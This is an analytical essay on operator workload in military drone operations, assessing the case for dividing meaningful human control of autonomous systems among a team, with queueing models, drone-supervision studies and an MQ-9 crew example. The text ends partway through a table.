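# Operator workload in complex military operations and the case for controlling autonomous systems by team

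## The argument for spreading control over a team

Autonomous military systems are machines, or groups of machines directed as one, that do part of their task without continuous human input. People still direct them, and in the simplest case one person is enough. For example, a soldier can send a small reconnaissance drone over a ridge, watch the video on a hand-held screen and point the camera at anything worth a closer look. The drone keeps itself level, so the soldier can focus mostly on the video.

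Suppose the drone carries a weapon. The soldier has to identify what is on the screen and decide whether the law permits attacking it. If families live next door to the target, the soldier also has to keep track of who is at home. Then the enemy jams the radio link, so the picture freezes and commands arrive late. A commander calls to ask how many people are on the roof. A trained person could do any one of these jobs, but doing them all at once may be too much. One proposed answer is to divide control among several operators.

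Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), of the Dutch research institute TNO and the University of New South Wales, are among those who propose spreading control over a team. Their argument for it in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* is very short and relies on some terms that need explaining first.

### Awareness, workload and control

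Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around the task. Mica Endsley, the engineer behind the best-known model of it, distinguishes three levels. The first is perceiving what matters, the second is understanding it, and the third is projecting what will happen next. A drone operator might see two figures on a roof, understand that they have rifles and are firing at friendly troops, and predict that they will be down the stairs and among the neighbours before a missile could arrive. An operator has to notice the figures to understand them, but can also see everything and misread it.

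Van Diggelen and colleagues broaden the notion of situation awareness for military use. They include ethical and legal facts in a situation as well as physical ones, so an operator with good awareness also knows who would suffer from each possible action and how those people would regard it. The operator therefore has much more to keep in mind than the position of a moving object.

Task load is the set of demands a task makes, regardless of who performs it, such as the number of radio calls to answer or figures to follow. Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that those demands take up. Ten calls in five minutes are the same task load for a recruit and a veteran, but they leave the recruit with less attention for the screen. Dividing a task among people lowers the task load on each of them, while training lowers the workload without changing the task load. Van Diggelen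 and colleagues use only the term "workload" and do not define it, but they describe the effort of sustaining awareness and control, which fits this definition.

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep real influence over, and understanding of, decisions such as the use of force. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) attributes its influence to its specific focus on critical decisions about lethal force and on the quality of the control. Its legal content stayed unclear, however, and what it requires is still disputed. Puscas describes three ways of exercising control that diplomats now widely recognise: limits on the weapon itself, such as the type of target; limits on where people may use it; and interaction between human and machine during use. An order never to fly the armed drone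 over a town is an example of the second. The argument for a team concerns the third, which is the kind of control the soldier at the screen exercises.

Governments have not agreed on how much human control they must keep over autonomous weapons. In September 2026 an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects, adopted by consensus a report that requires "control and human judgement". The June draft had "human judgement and control". Portugal and Pakistan were among those who wanted to keep the June order because the new one could be read as allowing a machine to do the controlling, the South Korean weekly 한겨레21 reports in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control, while Austria insists that humans must always remain in control, according to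 the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Türkiye stated in another United Nations transcript that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not mean constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The review conference in November ended with an agreement to keep talking, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that it left open whether any future measures would bind states.

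The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), called testing and adequate predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control. It was commenting on a draft, and 한겨레21 found that the final report no longer contains the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" or "explainable". Van Diggelen and colleagues agree on predictability, arguing that control is meaningful only if the machine behaves predictably enough and the people have enough mental resources to control it. The argument for spreading control over a team addresses people's mental resources and assumes that the machine is reasonably predictable.

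In 2025 Pakistan drew a distinction between judgement and control that is also useful outside the negotiations. It defined judgement as answering questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Control is the ability to act on the answers by starting an attack, halting it, or changing its method or target. An operator can lose either one without the other. The soldier with the jammed link, for example, may know that the attack should stop but have no way to stop it.

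### One operator in the loop, then several

The simplest pattern that van Diggelen and colleagues describe is real-time control by one person. The operator starts with an accurate understanding of the machine's surroundings and of what the machine is doing. The operator then assesses the situation, thinks of possible courses of action, picks one and instructs the machine, which immediately does exactly as instructed. This changes the situation, the operator takes in the change, and the cycle repeats.

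This kind of control includes steering by hand, but also supervising a largely automatic machine and stepping in when necessary, as long as the operator acts on current information and the machine reacts immediately. The paper's example is a small drone, such as the Black Hornet or a quadcopter, controlled by a single operator on the move. Even an unarmed drone raises a moral issue, because surveillance intrudes on civilians' privacy and the operator has to weigh that against the mission. The authors think a well-designed interface can give one person enough awareness and the right controls to do this responsibly.

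The machine in the loop may also be a group of machines, such as a swarm, if the group can be treated as a single system. Deciding what counts as a single system can be difficult. The September 2026 report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components operating together. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the components that find, check and fire on a target may change from one engagement to the next. The group of people who control "the system" could then change too. A drone with one camera, one weapon and one radio link is a much simpler case and a better example for the argument.

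The team pattern keeps the same loop but replaces the single operator with several people, who gather awareness, share it and jointly exercise control. The paper's argument for this is two sentences long. In complex military operations, the operator's workload in sustaining awareness and control escalates. The paper offers distributing the control task among a team as a solution, without claiming it is the only one.

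Armed forces already share control in a looser sense. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, an earlier chapter by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), cites an analysis that lists 24 stages of decision, from the political choice to go to war down to the execution of an attack, with different people deciding at different stages. That divides control over time and rank, whereas in the team pattern several people control the same machine at the same time, as the crew of an MQ-9 Reaper drone do.

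Under the pattern, each team member can have "partial and localized" awareness, and only the team as a whole needs complete awareness. This is supposed to reduce each operator's workload. If everyone had to know everything, a second operator would take over some of the manual work but none of the monitoring. The paper gives no test for completeness, though, and it sets a lower standard for a lone operator. That person needs awareness of good quality and an accurate understanding, and can have both while missing a good deal. It seems fairest to read "complete" as "everything that the decision at hand depends on".

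Both patterns also assume a working radio link and events slow enough for people to follow. In the opening example, if jamming only weakens the link, a second operator may help by managing it while the first watches the target. If the enemy cuts the link altogether, three operators can do no more than one. More operators would not help in defence against hypersonic missiles either, which the authors describe as too fast for people to intervene in real time. For such conditions, they turn to three other patterns, which rely on instructions given beforehand or on machines that act as teammates.

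### Six premises

The two sentences omit much of the argument, so the list below reconstructs it. Van Diggelen and colleagues do not set it out in this form.

1. Control is meaningful only if whoever controls the system has situation awareness and the capacity to act on it.
2. The more complex an operation becomes, the more work it takes to keep both.
3. One person's capacity is limited, and that work can exceed it.
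4. A team can hold awareness that no member holds alone.
5. A team can act on that awareness in time.
6. Coordination costs less than the relief it brings.

If all six premises hold, then in some operations a team can keep meaningful control where a single operator would lose it. The first three are enough to show that a lone operator may struggle to keep control, but they don't show that a team is the right solution, since a simpler mission or a more capable machine could also help.

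The authors do argue for the first premise. They treat awareness as a precondition for assessing a situation and choosing what to do, and they say outright that control without sufficient mental resources is not meaningful. The 2023 chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues adds the example of a self-driving car that hands over to its driver in the middle of a difficult traffic situation. The driver is then only nominally in charge, with neither the time nor the awareness to intervene, but takes the blame for a design fault if there is a crash. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* also holds that control rests first of all on knowledge of the weapon, combined with knowledge of the situation on the ground, and lists a controller's lack of situational awareness among the ways control fails. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) likewise calls users' functional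 understanding of a system a key component. Although much else about meaningful human control is in dispute, this premise looks fairly safe.

Van Diggelen and colleagues rely on other people's work for the fourth premise, that a team can know more than any of its members. They take the term "distributed situation awareness" from research on teams and treat such awareness as a necessary condition of shared control. They do not discuss what it means for a team to know something, a question with its own literature.

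The fifth premise, that a group with the right mental state can exercise control, is asserted once, with no mention of time. Yet a team can satisfy the fourth premise and fail the fifth. Suppose one operator watches the camera and another has the trigger. A child walks into the courtyard and the camera operator sees it. The operator with the trigger is busy answering the commander and does not hear the warning until the missile has been fired. Between them, the two operators had all the awareness that the decision required, but for about three seconds the one with the trigger did not know about the child.

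The sixth premise is entirely implicit. The authors call communication among team members essential, but they treat it as a condition for the designers to meet and never count it as work that the operators have to do. A small calculation shows how much depends on it. Let *w* be the workload of a lone operator, with 1 standing for that person's full capacity, so that anything above 1 is overload. Let *n* equally capable operators split the work evenly, and let *k* be the extra workload that coordination puts on each of them. Each then carries

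*w*/*n* + *k*.

The team lightens everyone's load as long as *k* is smaller than *w* − *w*/*n*. If a lone operator is 40 per cent over capacity, *w* is 1.4. With one colleague added, each has 0.7 from the original work. If coordination adds 0.5 to that, each has a load of 1.2. This is less than 1.4, so the sixth premise holds, but both operators are still overloaded. To bring them within capacity, coordination can add no more than 0.3 each. The numbers are invented, and real work rarely splits evenly, since both operators will probably need to know where the civilians are. But the example shows that the sixth premise guarantees only an improvement. Whether the team can cope depends on how overloaded the lone operator was.

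Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge other kinds of drawbacks. More controllers make it harder to say who is responsible, and they say designers should have a compelling reason to move to a higher-numbered pattern, because it requires a more sophisticated system. They name four conditions that favour such a move: a fast tempo, the need for radio silence, poor communication links and a large number of machines. They do not include an operator overwhelmed by a complex operation. They even suggest that lower-numbered patterns may suit tasks with high unpredictability and risk, which is odd given their claim that complex operations call for the second pattern instead of the first. They probably have the later patterns in mind, since radio silence is a reason to give up real-time control, not to add people to it. Still, designers are left without guidance on when to add a second operator.

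The second and third premises would have to supply that guidance, and they are weakly supported. The second premise, that complexity raises the work of keeping awareness and control, is stated without a citation. The 2023 chapter suggests how this might happen. It retells a case from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan, in which Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building and nobody knows whether there are families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, go in after the fighters, or withdraw. According to the chapter, small changes in context can have large implications for the moral assessment. If so, an operator watching such a building can never finish assessing it, because each new face at a window may reopen the question. This makes the second premise plausible, but the case shows moral difficulty, and difficult decisions don't always take the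 most attention.

The authors must accept the third premise, that people can run short of mental resources, because the requirement of sufficient resources would otherwise be pointless. They report no measurement of an operator's workload and do not say how much is too much for one person.

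## Why one operator's workload rises

The case for team control assumes that a more complex operation takes more work to follow and control, and that this work can exceed one person's capacity. The evidence for a limit on capacity is fairly good. The link between complexity and workload is less straightforward, because an operation can grow a great deal without giving the operator more to do.

Suppose one person at a ground station controls an armed surveillance aircraft circling over a town. Friendly troops are under fire in the street below, and the shots seem to come from a house with a walled courtyard.

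### The operator's jobs

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) divides the control of an unmanned aircraft into three nested loops. The innermost is flight control, which keeps the aircraft stable. The next is navigation, which means following a route, arriving on time and avoiding places where the enemy could shoot the aircraft down. The outermost is management of the mission and the payload, which is whatever the aircraft carries, here a camera and a missile. In this loop the operator decides where to look, who the people in the courtyard are and whether to fire.

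Work in an outer loop depends on the loops inside it. If the operator wants to see the back door of the house, the aircraft has to fly a different circle and stay in the air while it turns. Normally an autopilot handles the turn and the operator only chooses the new circle. If the autopilot fails, the operator has to fly by hand and nobody watches the back door. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) point out in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* that the flight loop is the most critical one and takes a great deal of attention from anyone working in it. Trouble in the inner loops therefore takes attention away from judgements about people, which are the main concern of meaningful human control.

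Health monitoring spans all three loops. The operator has to check that the engine, fuel, radio link and everything else are in order. To test how much work this can be, Porat and colleagues asked five experienced military operators to monitor five simulated aircraft with the method then in use. The operators compared each aircraft's 13 health readings with a paper checklist on which the permitted values changed with the stage of flight. Checking one aircraft took five minutes. Tracing a fault to its source took 13 minutes on average, and an aircraft could be off its route for three minutes before the operator noticed. The operators found the work exhausting in less than an hour and could not imagine adding a sixth aircraft.

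The researchers then changed the display to mark each reading as normal, doubtful or faulty and to show all the aircraft at once. Operators detected faults in about five seconds on average, and they did as well with ten aircraft as with five. With a single status icon for each aircraft and an alert when it left its route, they managed 15 to 17 aircraft. A later version added graphs that helped them find the cause of a fault, but they managed only ten aircraft because they spent more time investigating. The same five people tried every version, at least a month apart, so practice may account for some of the improvement, but it can hardly explain why the time to notice a wrong route fell from three minutes to five seconds.

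The operator also has to communicate, which is a job outside the three loops. The troops want to know what is behind the wall, the commander wants to know whether the missile is an option, and the person managing the airspace needs to know where the aircraft is going. Without these conversations, the operator may not even know which house the troops are sheltering in.

### How complexity adds demands

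Complexity can add to these jobs in several ways. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, write that a faster tempo, more information and more sources place higher cognitive demands on people who supervise several processes at once. If the gunmen change position every ten seconds instead of every two minutes, for example, the operator has to reassess the situation more often and make each decision sooner.

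Ambiguity about who is a civilian makes each demand on the operator last longer. An operator can recognise a uniformed soldier with a mortar at a glance, but a man in ordinary clothes with something long under his arm may take minutes, because the operator has to see where he goes, watch how others react to him and perhaps ask the troops whether they know him. In the closest task to this in the experiments of Porat and colleagues, ten experienced operators tracked a vehicle through a simulated city in which five to nine vehicles looked like it and buildings sometimes hid it. They had the camera locked on the target for only 31 per cent of the time with one aircraft, and 42 per cent with two aircraft that moved as a pair. Unlike civilians, however, the target carried a distinctive mark, so the operators knew what would identify it.

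A poor radio link also adds to the operator's workload. A pilot on board can look out of the window and feel the aircraft move. Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues (2023) note in *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station* that a remote operator has only sensor data and camera feeds, which are "prone to delays and dropouts". The operator then has to keep track of how old the picture is and whether the last command arrived. In NASA's trials of its own control software, where each operator had just one aircraft, someone failed to notice a lost link until after the flight, and in another case someone noticed a lost link but then learned that this was normal. The software also gave several unnecessary alerts on most flights, and the researchers warn that people who keep dismissing false alarms may stop reading the alerts.

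An operator who has to talk to more parties is interrupted more often. *NASA Study* (Chancey and Politowicz, 2024), a plan for an experiment on people who supervise several aircraft, lists voice and text messages among the things that interrupt monitoring. While the operator attends to a message, their memory of the main task fades, and when they look back they can fail to notice what changed on the screen in the meantime. The earlier experiments it reviews only partly support this. In one, interruptions made students who watched up to three videos worse at understanding what they had seen, but not significantly worse at perceiving it. In another, experts who paid more attention to a message box performed worse, yet answered questions about the situation no less accurately.

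Workload also depends on which demands arrive together. The psychologist Christopher Wickens argued in his multiple resource theory that people have several partly separate mental resources, so two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same one. The operator can listen to the radio while moving the camera, because one task uses hearing and language and the other uses sight and a sense of space. Reading a text message while watching the courtyard is much harder, since both need the eyes. It is also hard to remember one map reference while a soldier reads out another. Chancey and Politowicz deliberately created this kind of interference by interrupting people with a task in which they had to judge whether each shape on a screen appeared in the same position as the one three steps earlier. They chose this task partly because it loads memory for locations and relations, which people also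 need to keep track of aircraft.

Adding up an operator's jobs can give a misleading picture of workload. Two more radio channels may add little work while they are quiet, but a great deal once both carry map references.

### How researchers measure workload and awareness

The most common measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers usually combine the six ratings into a single score. The questionnaire is cheap and easy to use, but it depends on memory and self-knowledge, so an operator who never noticed the people at the back door may sincerely report that the mission was easy.

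Physiological measures avoid this problem because they don't depend on what people remember. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) is a study of delivery-drone pilots by Oregon State University and the drone company Wing. The pilots wore a chest strap, eye-tracking glasses, a microphone and forearm bands that recorded muscle activity. An algorithm used heart rate, breathing, pupil size, blinking, voice and other signals to estimate workload from 0 to 100 at each moment of the session. The researchers counted scores below 20 as underload and scores of 60 or more as overload. However, a racing heart can come from fear as well as from hard thinking, which is a minor problem in an office but probably a serious one in combat.

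A third approach gives the operator an extra task, such as pressing a key whenever a light comes on. If the operator responds late or not at all, the main task presumably leaves little spare capacity. However, the extra task can interfere with the main task, and it only detects a shortage of the resources it uses. For example, an operator whose eyes are fully occupied might still respond promptly to a tone.

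Awareness needs a different kind of test from workload, because how busy operators are doesn't show how well they understand the situation. In the standard method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, researchers freeze a simulation at random moments, ask what was going on, and compare the answers with the simulator's record. Chancey and Politowicz planned an experiment in which people would give the positions, altitudes and headings of the aircraft, and the sector each would enter next. Their plan classes the last of these as a test of understanding, the second level of Endsley's model, and the others as tests of perception. Adams and colleagues questioned pilots while the simulation was running. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness* uses another method, measuring how quickly a pilot's gaze reaches a drone when a question about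 its location appears.

All of these methods are easier to use in a laboratory than in war, where nobody can pause an attack to ask the operator about the courtyard.

### A queue for one person's attention

Utilisation, the fraction of time an operator is busy, is easier to calculate than workload. Chancey and Politowicz cite earlier work by Cummings and Guerlain suggesting that performance drops significantly when utilisation exceeds 70 per cent. The mathematics of queues explains at least part of why performance would drop while operators still have almost a third of their time free.

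Treat the operator as a clerk at a counter with one window. Demands arrive at random, at an average rate of *a* per minute, and the operator deals with them one at a time in order of arrival. Each takes an average time *s*, with random variation (an exponential distribution, in which most demands are short and a few are long). Utilisation is then

*u* = *a* × *s*.

To find the average wait *W*, suppose that a new demand finds *L* others ahead of it on average, including the one in progress. Each will take another *s* on average, so *W* = *L* × *s*. And *L* must equal the arrival rate times the total time that a demand spends in the system, which is *a* × (*W* + *s*). Putting the two together gives *W* = *u* × (*W* + *s*), and therefore

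*W* = *s* × *u*/(1 − *u*).

If demands take 30 seconds on average, the waits are as follows.

| Demands per minute | Utilisation | Average wait before the operator starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 1.4 | 70% | 70 seconds |
| 1.6 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 1.8 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |

The last two rows differ by only one extra demand every five minutes, but that more than doubles the wait. At two demands a minute, the queue keeps growing. The model shows no sudden change at 70 per cent. A 70-second wait is usually acceptable for a fuel reading, but not for a warning that children have entered the courtyard.

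Ambiguity lengthens waits even if the average time per demand stays the same. Suppose that nine demands in ten take 10 seconds, but the tenth involves a person whom the operator can't easily identify and takes three and a half minutes. The average is still 30 seconds, and at 1.6 demands a minute utilisation is still 80 per cent. But the average wait rises from two minutes to five, because other demands build up during each long case. This result comes from a standard extension of the formula that accounts for variation in length. Average utilisation can therefore hide a serious problem in an operation where most people are easy to identify and a few are very hard.

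Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes one of the fuller models built on this idea. It treats supervision as a flow of tasks, so that designers can track workload and progress together. The simple version above leaves out a good deal. Real operators handle urgent demands first rather than in order of arrival, so they answer the warning about the children quickly and leave the fuel for longer. They may hurry when the queue grows, and make more mistakes as a result. Switching between demands takes time, and some demands, such as following a moving vehicle, never end. One demand can also cause another, as when a commander who gets no answer calls again, or a missed turn leads to a search for the lost vehicle. In combat, demands tend to come in bursts, so an operator with little to do on average can still be overwhelmed for two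 critical minutes. A second operator would shorten the waits, though time spent coordinating would offset some of the gain.

The model also assumes that the operator knows the demand is there. An operator can miss a figure slipping through the back door because, unlike a telephone call, it comes with no alert.

### When there is too little to do

On these assumptions, the average wait is only about three seconds when an operator is busy 10 per cent of the time. But people can lose awareness at low workload as well as at high, and Chancey and Politowicz mention boredom and complacency as reasons.

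Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which mostly concerns industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. But taking over well requires practice and a current understanding of the process, and the operator used to get both from doing the work that the machine now does. People are also bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites vigilance research that found that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.

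An armed surveillance aircraft may circle a quiet street for hours while the autopilot flies and software monitors the engine. If gunfire then starts, the operator goes from having almost nothing to do to having almost too much. The operator may not have noticed which families came home in the last hour and now has no time to find out. Automating these inner loops therefore lowers workload without guaranteeing awareness. This also complicates the case for a team, because splitting the work of the quiet hours between two people gives each even less to do.

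### Does the number of vehicles matter?

Ten aircraft don't necessarily bring ten times the demands of one, so the number of vehicles is an imperfect stand-in for workload, though people often use it. Estimates of how many vehicles one person can handle vary a great deal. Chancey and Politowicz list studies that arrived at two, four, five and eight aircraft, another that arrived at twelve missiles, and the delivery company Zipline's ratio of 24 aircraft to one supervisor. NASA's Sadler and Brandt attribute the exact number largely to the level of automation and the task load. In the tracking task, a second aircraft even helped the operator, and many operators used one camera for a wide view and the other for a close-up.

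Adams and colleagues ran the most direct test. They expected that more drones and more launch sites would not harm pilots' performance, and they worked with Wing, which would presumably save money if one pilot could supervise more drones. Six of Wing's certified pilots each supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth in two one-hour sessions. One screen showed the drones and another showed nearby crewed aircraft. The drones flew themselves, while the pilot watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather and, if necessary, paused the system, which stopped further drones from taking off.

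In the first session, three pilots had 10 launch sites and the other three had 24, with about 30 drones in the air in both cases. In the second session, all six had 24 launch sites and far more drones. Each session had the same six ten-minute parts: three routine periods, one with a single crewed aircraft approaching, one with two crewed aircraft approaching, and finally a change to weather in which the pilots should have paused deliveries.

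| | 10 sites, few drones | 24 sites, few drones | 24 sites, many drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average drones in the air | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload estimated from sensors (0–100) | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload as pilots rated it (rescaled) | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

The workload estimates changed little and stayed well below overload. Having 24 launch sites instead of 10 made no major difference either, although the pilots with 24 sites clicked, zoomed and consulted their materials almost twice as often. This may have had little to do with the launch sites, because the two groups were made up of different pilots and the number of such actions varied enormously between pilots.

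The researchers also compared the pilots with a computer model of workload. They had already adapted the model so that each extra drone added less workload than the one before, reasoning that people scan a crowded screen fairly efficiently. The workload of watching *n* drones was *a* × (1 + 0.5 ln *n*), where *a* is now the workload of watching one. Under this formula, going from 30 drones to 76 raises the workload by about 17 per cent, whereas a proportional increase would more than double it. With the other tasks included, the model predicted scores of 78 and 92, far into overload, while the sensors gave about 29. The researchers blame the limits of the modelling tool, but the two scales may also measure slightly different things.

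Adams and colleagues conclude that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm a pilot's performance. That seems too strong for a study of six pilots, especially because the session with many drones always came second, when practice could have hidden a rise in workload. For reasons the researchers could not find, the pilots tested in the first week had about 90 drones in the second session, while those tested in the second week had only about 62. Both groups had had the same practice, and their workload did not differ substantially, which partly answers the objection about practice, although the groups were tiny.

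The 18 questions about the situation in each session were also rather easy. In routine periods, a pilot asked to pick out the most erratic aircraft could correctly name any aircraft on the screen, and "no" was usually the right answer to the questions about expected changes. Someone who followed these two rules without understanding the situation would have got at least 14 right. The high scores in the table are therefore weak evidence of good awareness.

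The evidence is weak that pilots became less aware of the situation while their workload was low. Adams told a meeting of the m:N Working Group, a body of officials, companies and researchers concerned with crews that jointly manage several aircraft, that pilots had their lowest workload but reduced awareness when two crewed aircraft approached, according to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025). If so, pilots could be losing track of the situation without it showing in their workload readings. But the dip in workload was not statistically reliable. Workload in that period was the lowest of the six only in the session with many drones; in the other sessions, it was lower still in the routine period that followed. The reduced awareness consists of three wrong answers, two of them from one pilot and the third a "maybe".

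In the first session, more than two minutes after bad weather appeared on the screen, four of the six pilots still had not paused deliveries, probably because they hadn't noticed it. Three of them still hadn't paused deliveries when the next question came, three and a half minutes later. Their workload was low at the time. Nine of the twelve wrong answers in the study came from this task, which fits Bainbridge's account better than any explanation based on overload. The pilots did better in the second session, which the researchers attributed to learning and to better briefings about when the weather report would change.

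The queue helps to explain why the number of drones mattered so little. Utilisation depends on how often demands reach the operator and how long each one takes. A delivery drone that needs nothing from the pilot adds no work, so 76 drones take hardly more work than 30. The demands in this study came from crewed aircraft and the weather, and the pilot could respond to either with one decision for the whole fleet.

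Adams told the working group that communication requirements, not the number of aircraft, drove changes in workload and performance. The study with Wing can't establish this, because its pilots' only communication duty was to monitor a chat window, which they hardly looked at. Adams was drawing on a comparison of three kinds of operation, and also named the operator's role, the complexity of the environment and the size of the area as factors. The conclusion is still plausible. Operators have to respond in a conversation, which interrupts whatever they are doing and takes up the memory they need for names and map references, and better autopilots don't make those conversations shorter.

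Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology reached a seemingly opposite result. According to Aerospace America, they ran simulations in which people supervised several aircraft, and showed operators still images of a control screen with ten. The operators worried about the amount of information and thought that monitoring ten aircraft would greatly reduce their attention to the rest of the display. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new interface. A consultant who heard the presentation took this to mean that more than four aircraft would be a problem.

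This evidence is weaker than that of Adams and colleagues because it consists of opinions about still images, and nobody measured how well people performed with ten aircraft. It also doesn't really contradict their findings. NASA's control software grew out of a program for flying individual drones, and its operators load a flight plan, launch the aircraft, follow it and land it. When a NASA researcher used an early version to control two aircraft at once, the lessons included a need for more awareness of the aircraft not in focus and for a check on which one was about to receive a command. Each aircraft adds demands in that kind of work, whereas Wing's pilots had a screen full of drones that they could mostly leave alone. Michael Politowicz, one of the NASA researchers, accepts that the results may not apply to all drone operations, and says that the number of aircraft per operator depends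 on what the operator has to do.

### From delivery drones to combat

The finding that the number of machines is a poor guide to workload probably applies to military operations too. For example, the operator of the armed aircraft over the courtyard may have too much to do even with only one machine. The finding also implies that no single fan-out, the number of machines one person can run at once, will suit every task.

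The low workload in the Wing study probably doesn't carry over. Its pilots could pause deliveries whenever they were unsure, and usually the worst result was a late parcel. The operator over the courtyard has no such safe option, because troops in the street may die if the operator waits and a family may die if the operator fires. Wing's pilots also had a display of crewed aircraft that broadcast their positions, whereas gunmen try to stay hidden. The simulated drones behaved as designed, and no one tried to interfere with them. Chris Lyman of the US Army told the same working group about jamming, limited communications, inconsistent status updates, time pressure and soldiers who have to take over a machine while doing other jobs. Each of these adds demands, prolongs them or interrupts the operator, and several involve the communication that Adams considers so important.

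The experiments of Porat and colleagues come closer to military work. In one, ten experienced operators each used three simulated aircraft to guard a building with several entrances, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Each scenario lasted four minutes and contained eight events, no two of which appeared at the same time. Only three operators completed the scenarios with some degree of success, and the other seven gave up before the end. An operator who needed 30 seconds for each event would have had no time left. How long the events took is unknown, and following a vehicle is continuous work. Still, the result is good evidence that reconnaissance can exceed what one trained person can do, even without a weapon to fire or a commander on the radio.

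None of these experiments measured the workload of one person controlling one armed aircraft near civilians, so applying their results to that case is an inference. The inference seems reasonable when the demands on the operator are frequent, take long to resolve, and compete for the same visual attention and memory. Large or dangerous operations do not always create such demands. Someone deciding whether one operator is enough would learn more from counting the calls, alerts and unidentified people the operator must deal with in the busiest few minutes than from counting aircraft. A better display may also remove some of those demands, as it removed the paper checklists, before a second operator is needed.

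## Ways of dividing control among people

How much a second operator helps with the armed aircraft over the courtyard depends on how the two divide the work. If the second operator takes over the flying, the first can keep watching the back door. Having the second operator take the night shift instead lets the first sleep, but the first must still handle the most demanding two minutes of the day alone.

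### Five ways to divide the work

One way to divide control is by function, with each person doing a different kind of job. *Teams*, part of an online survey of research on human–robot interaction, describes the usual arrangement for unmanned aircraft, in which a pilot navigates and flies while a second person manages the cameras and other payload. Over the courtyard, the first operator could keep the camera and give up the flying and the engine checks. An autopilot failure would no longer distract anyone from the back door. But the first operator would still have to work out who the people in the courtyard are, which may be the hardest job, and would now need the pilot's help. To see the back door, the first operator would have to ask the pilot to fly a different circle, and the pilot would have to understand why.

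Operators can also work as a sector team, in which each takes a fixed set of vehicles or a fixed area. Two people with ten aircraft might take five each, or one might take everything north of a river and the other everything south of it. Each has fewer machines to look after but still does every kind of job for them. They depend on each other at the boundary. When a suspicious car drives south across the river, the northern operator has to describe it well enough for the southern one to pick it out. Two people with a single aircraft can divide its picture, so that one watches a building's front door and the other the back. If a man leaves by the front and comes in again at the back, they may count him as two men.

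In a pool team, any operator may take any part of the work, for example by answering whichever demand has waited longest. The main benefit is shorter waits. In the earlier queueing example, 1.6 demands a minute at 30 seconds each meant an average wait of two minutes for a lone operator. If a second operator takes a fixed half of the demands, the queueing formula gives an average wait of 20 seconds. If both answer a single queue, the wait falls to about six seconds, because no demand waits for one operator while the other is idle. (For two operators with a single queue, the formula becomes *W* = *s* × *u*²/(1 − *u*²), where *u* is the utilisation of each, here 40 per cent.)

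The six-second figure is based on the assumption that either operator can take up any demand without preparation. In practice, an operator who answers a call about "the man in the blue jacket" must already know which man that is. Members of a pool team therefore have to follow nearly the whole operation, so pooling reduces each member's monitoring work much less than their answering work. They also have to tell each other who has taken which demand. Experiments are needed to determine whether the shorter queue makes up for this. A pool suits separate demands, such as messages and alerts, better than continuous ones, such as steering, because two people can hardly take turns every few seconds. When there are many machines, operators can pass control of whole machines to one another. According to *Teams*, some researchers therefore ask how many people a fixed number of robots needs, rather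 than how many robots one person can manage.

Dividing the work by time means working in shifts. This reduces fatigue, but whoever is on duty still has the full workload. The incoming operator depends on what the outgoing one remembers to pass on, such as which families came home an hour ago. Because people on different shifts don't control the aircraft together, shifts alone are not distributed control.

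The last option is to divide the work by level, so that one person decides and others carry out the decision. The operator watching the courtyard could leave the decision whether to attack, and the long conversations with headquarters, to a commander. The operator would still have to notice what happens in the courtyard, and the commander would know only what the operator reports or the video shows. Each may also have to wait for the other. *Teams* also raises the question of how to resolve conflicts when several people can instruct the same robot. Without a rule for this, the operator could get contradictory orders and have the added work of sorting them out.

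### The crew of an MQ-9 Reaper

The MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted American aircraft, combines several of these divisions. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* lists a basic crew of two, a pilot and a sensor operator. Another version, the *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*, adds a mission coordinator "when required". Van Diggelen and colleagues, who use the Reaper as their example of team control, also include an intelligence analyst.

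| | What they see | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Flight displays and the video | Fly the aircraft, command the mission and fire |
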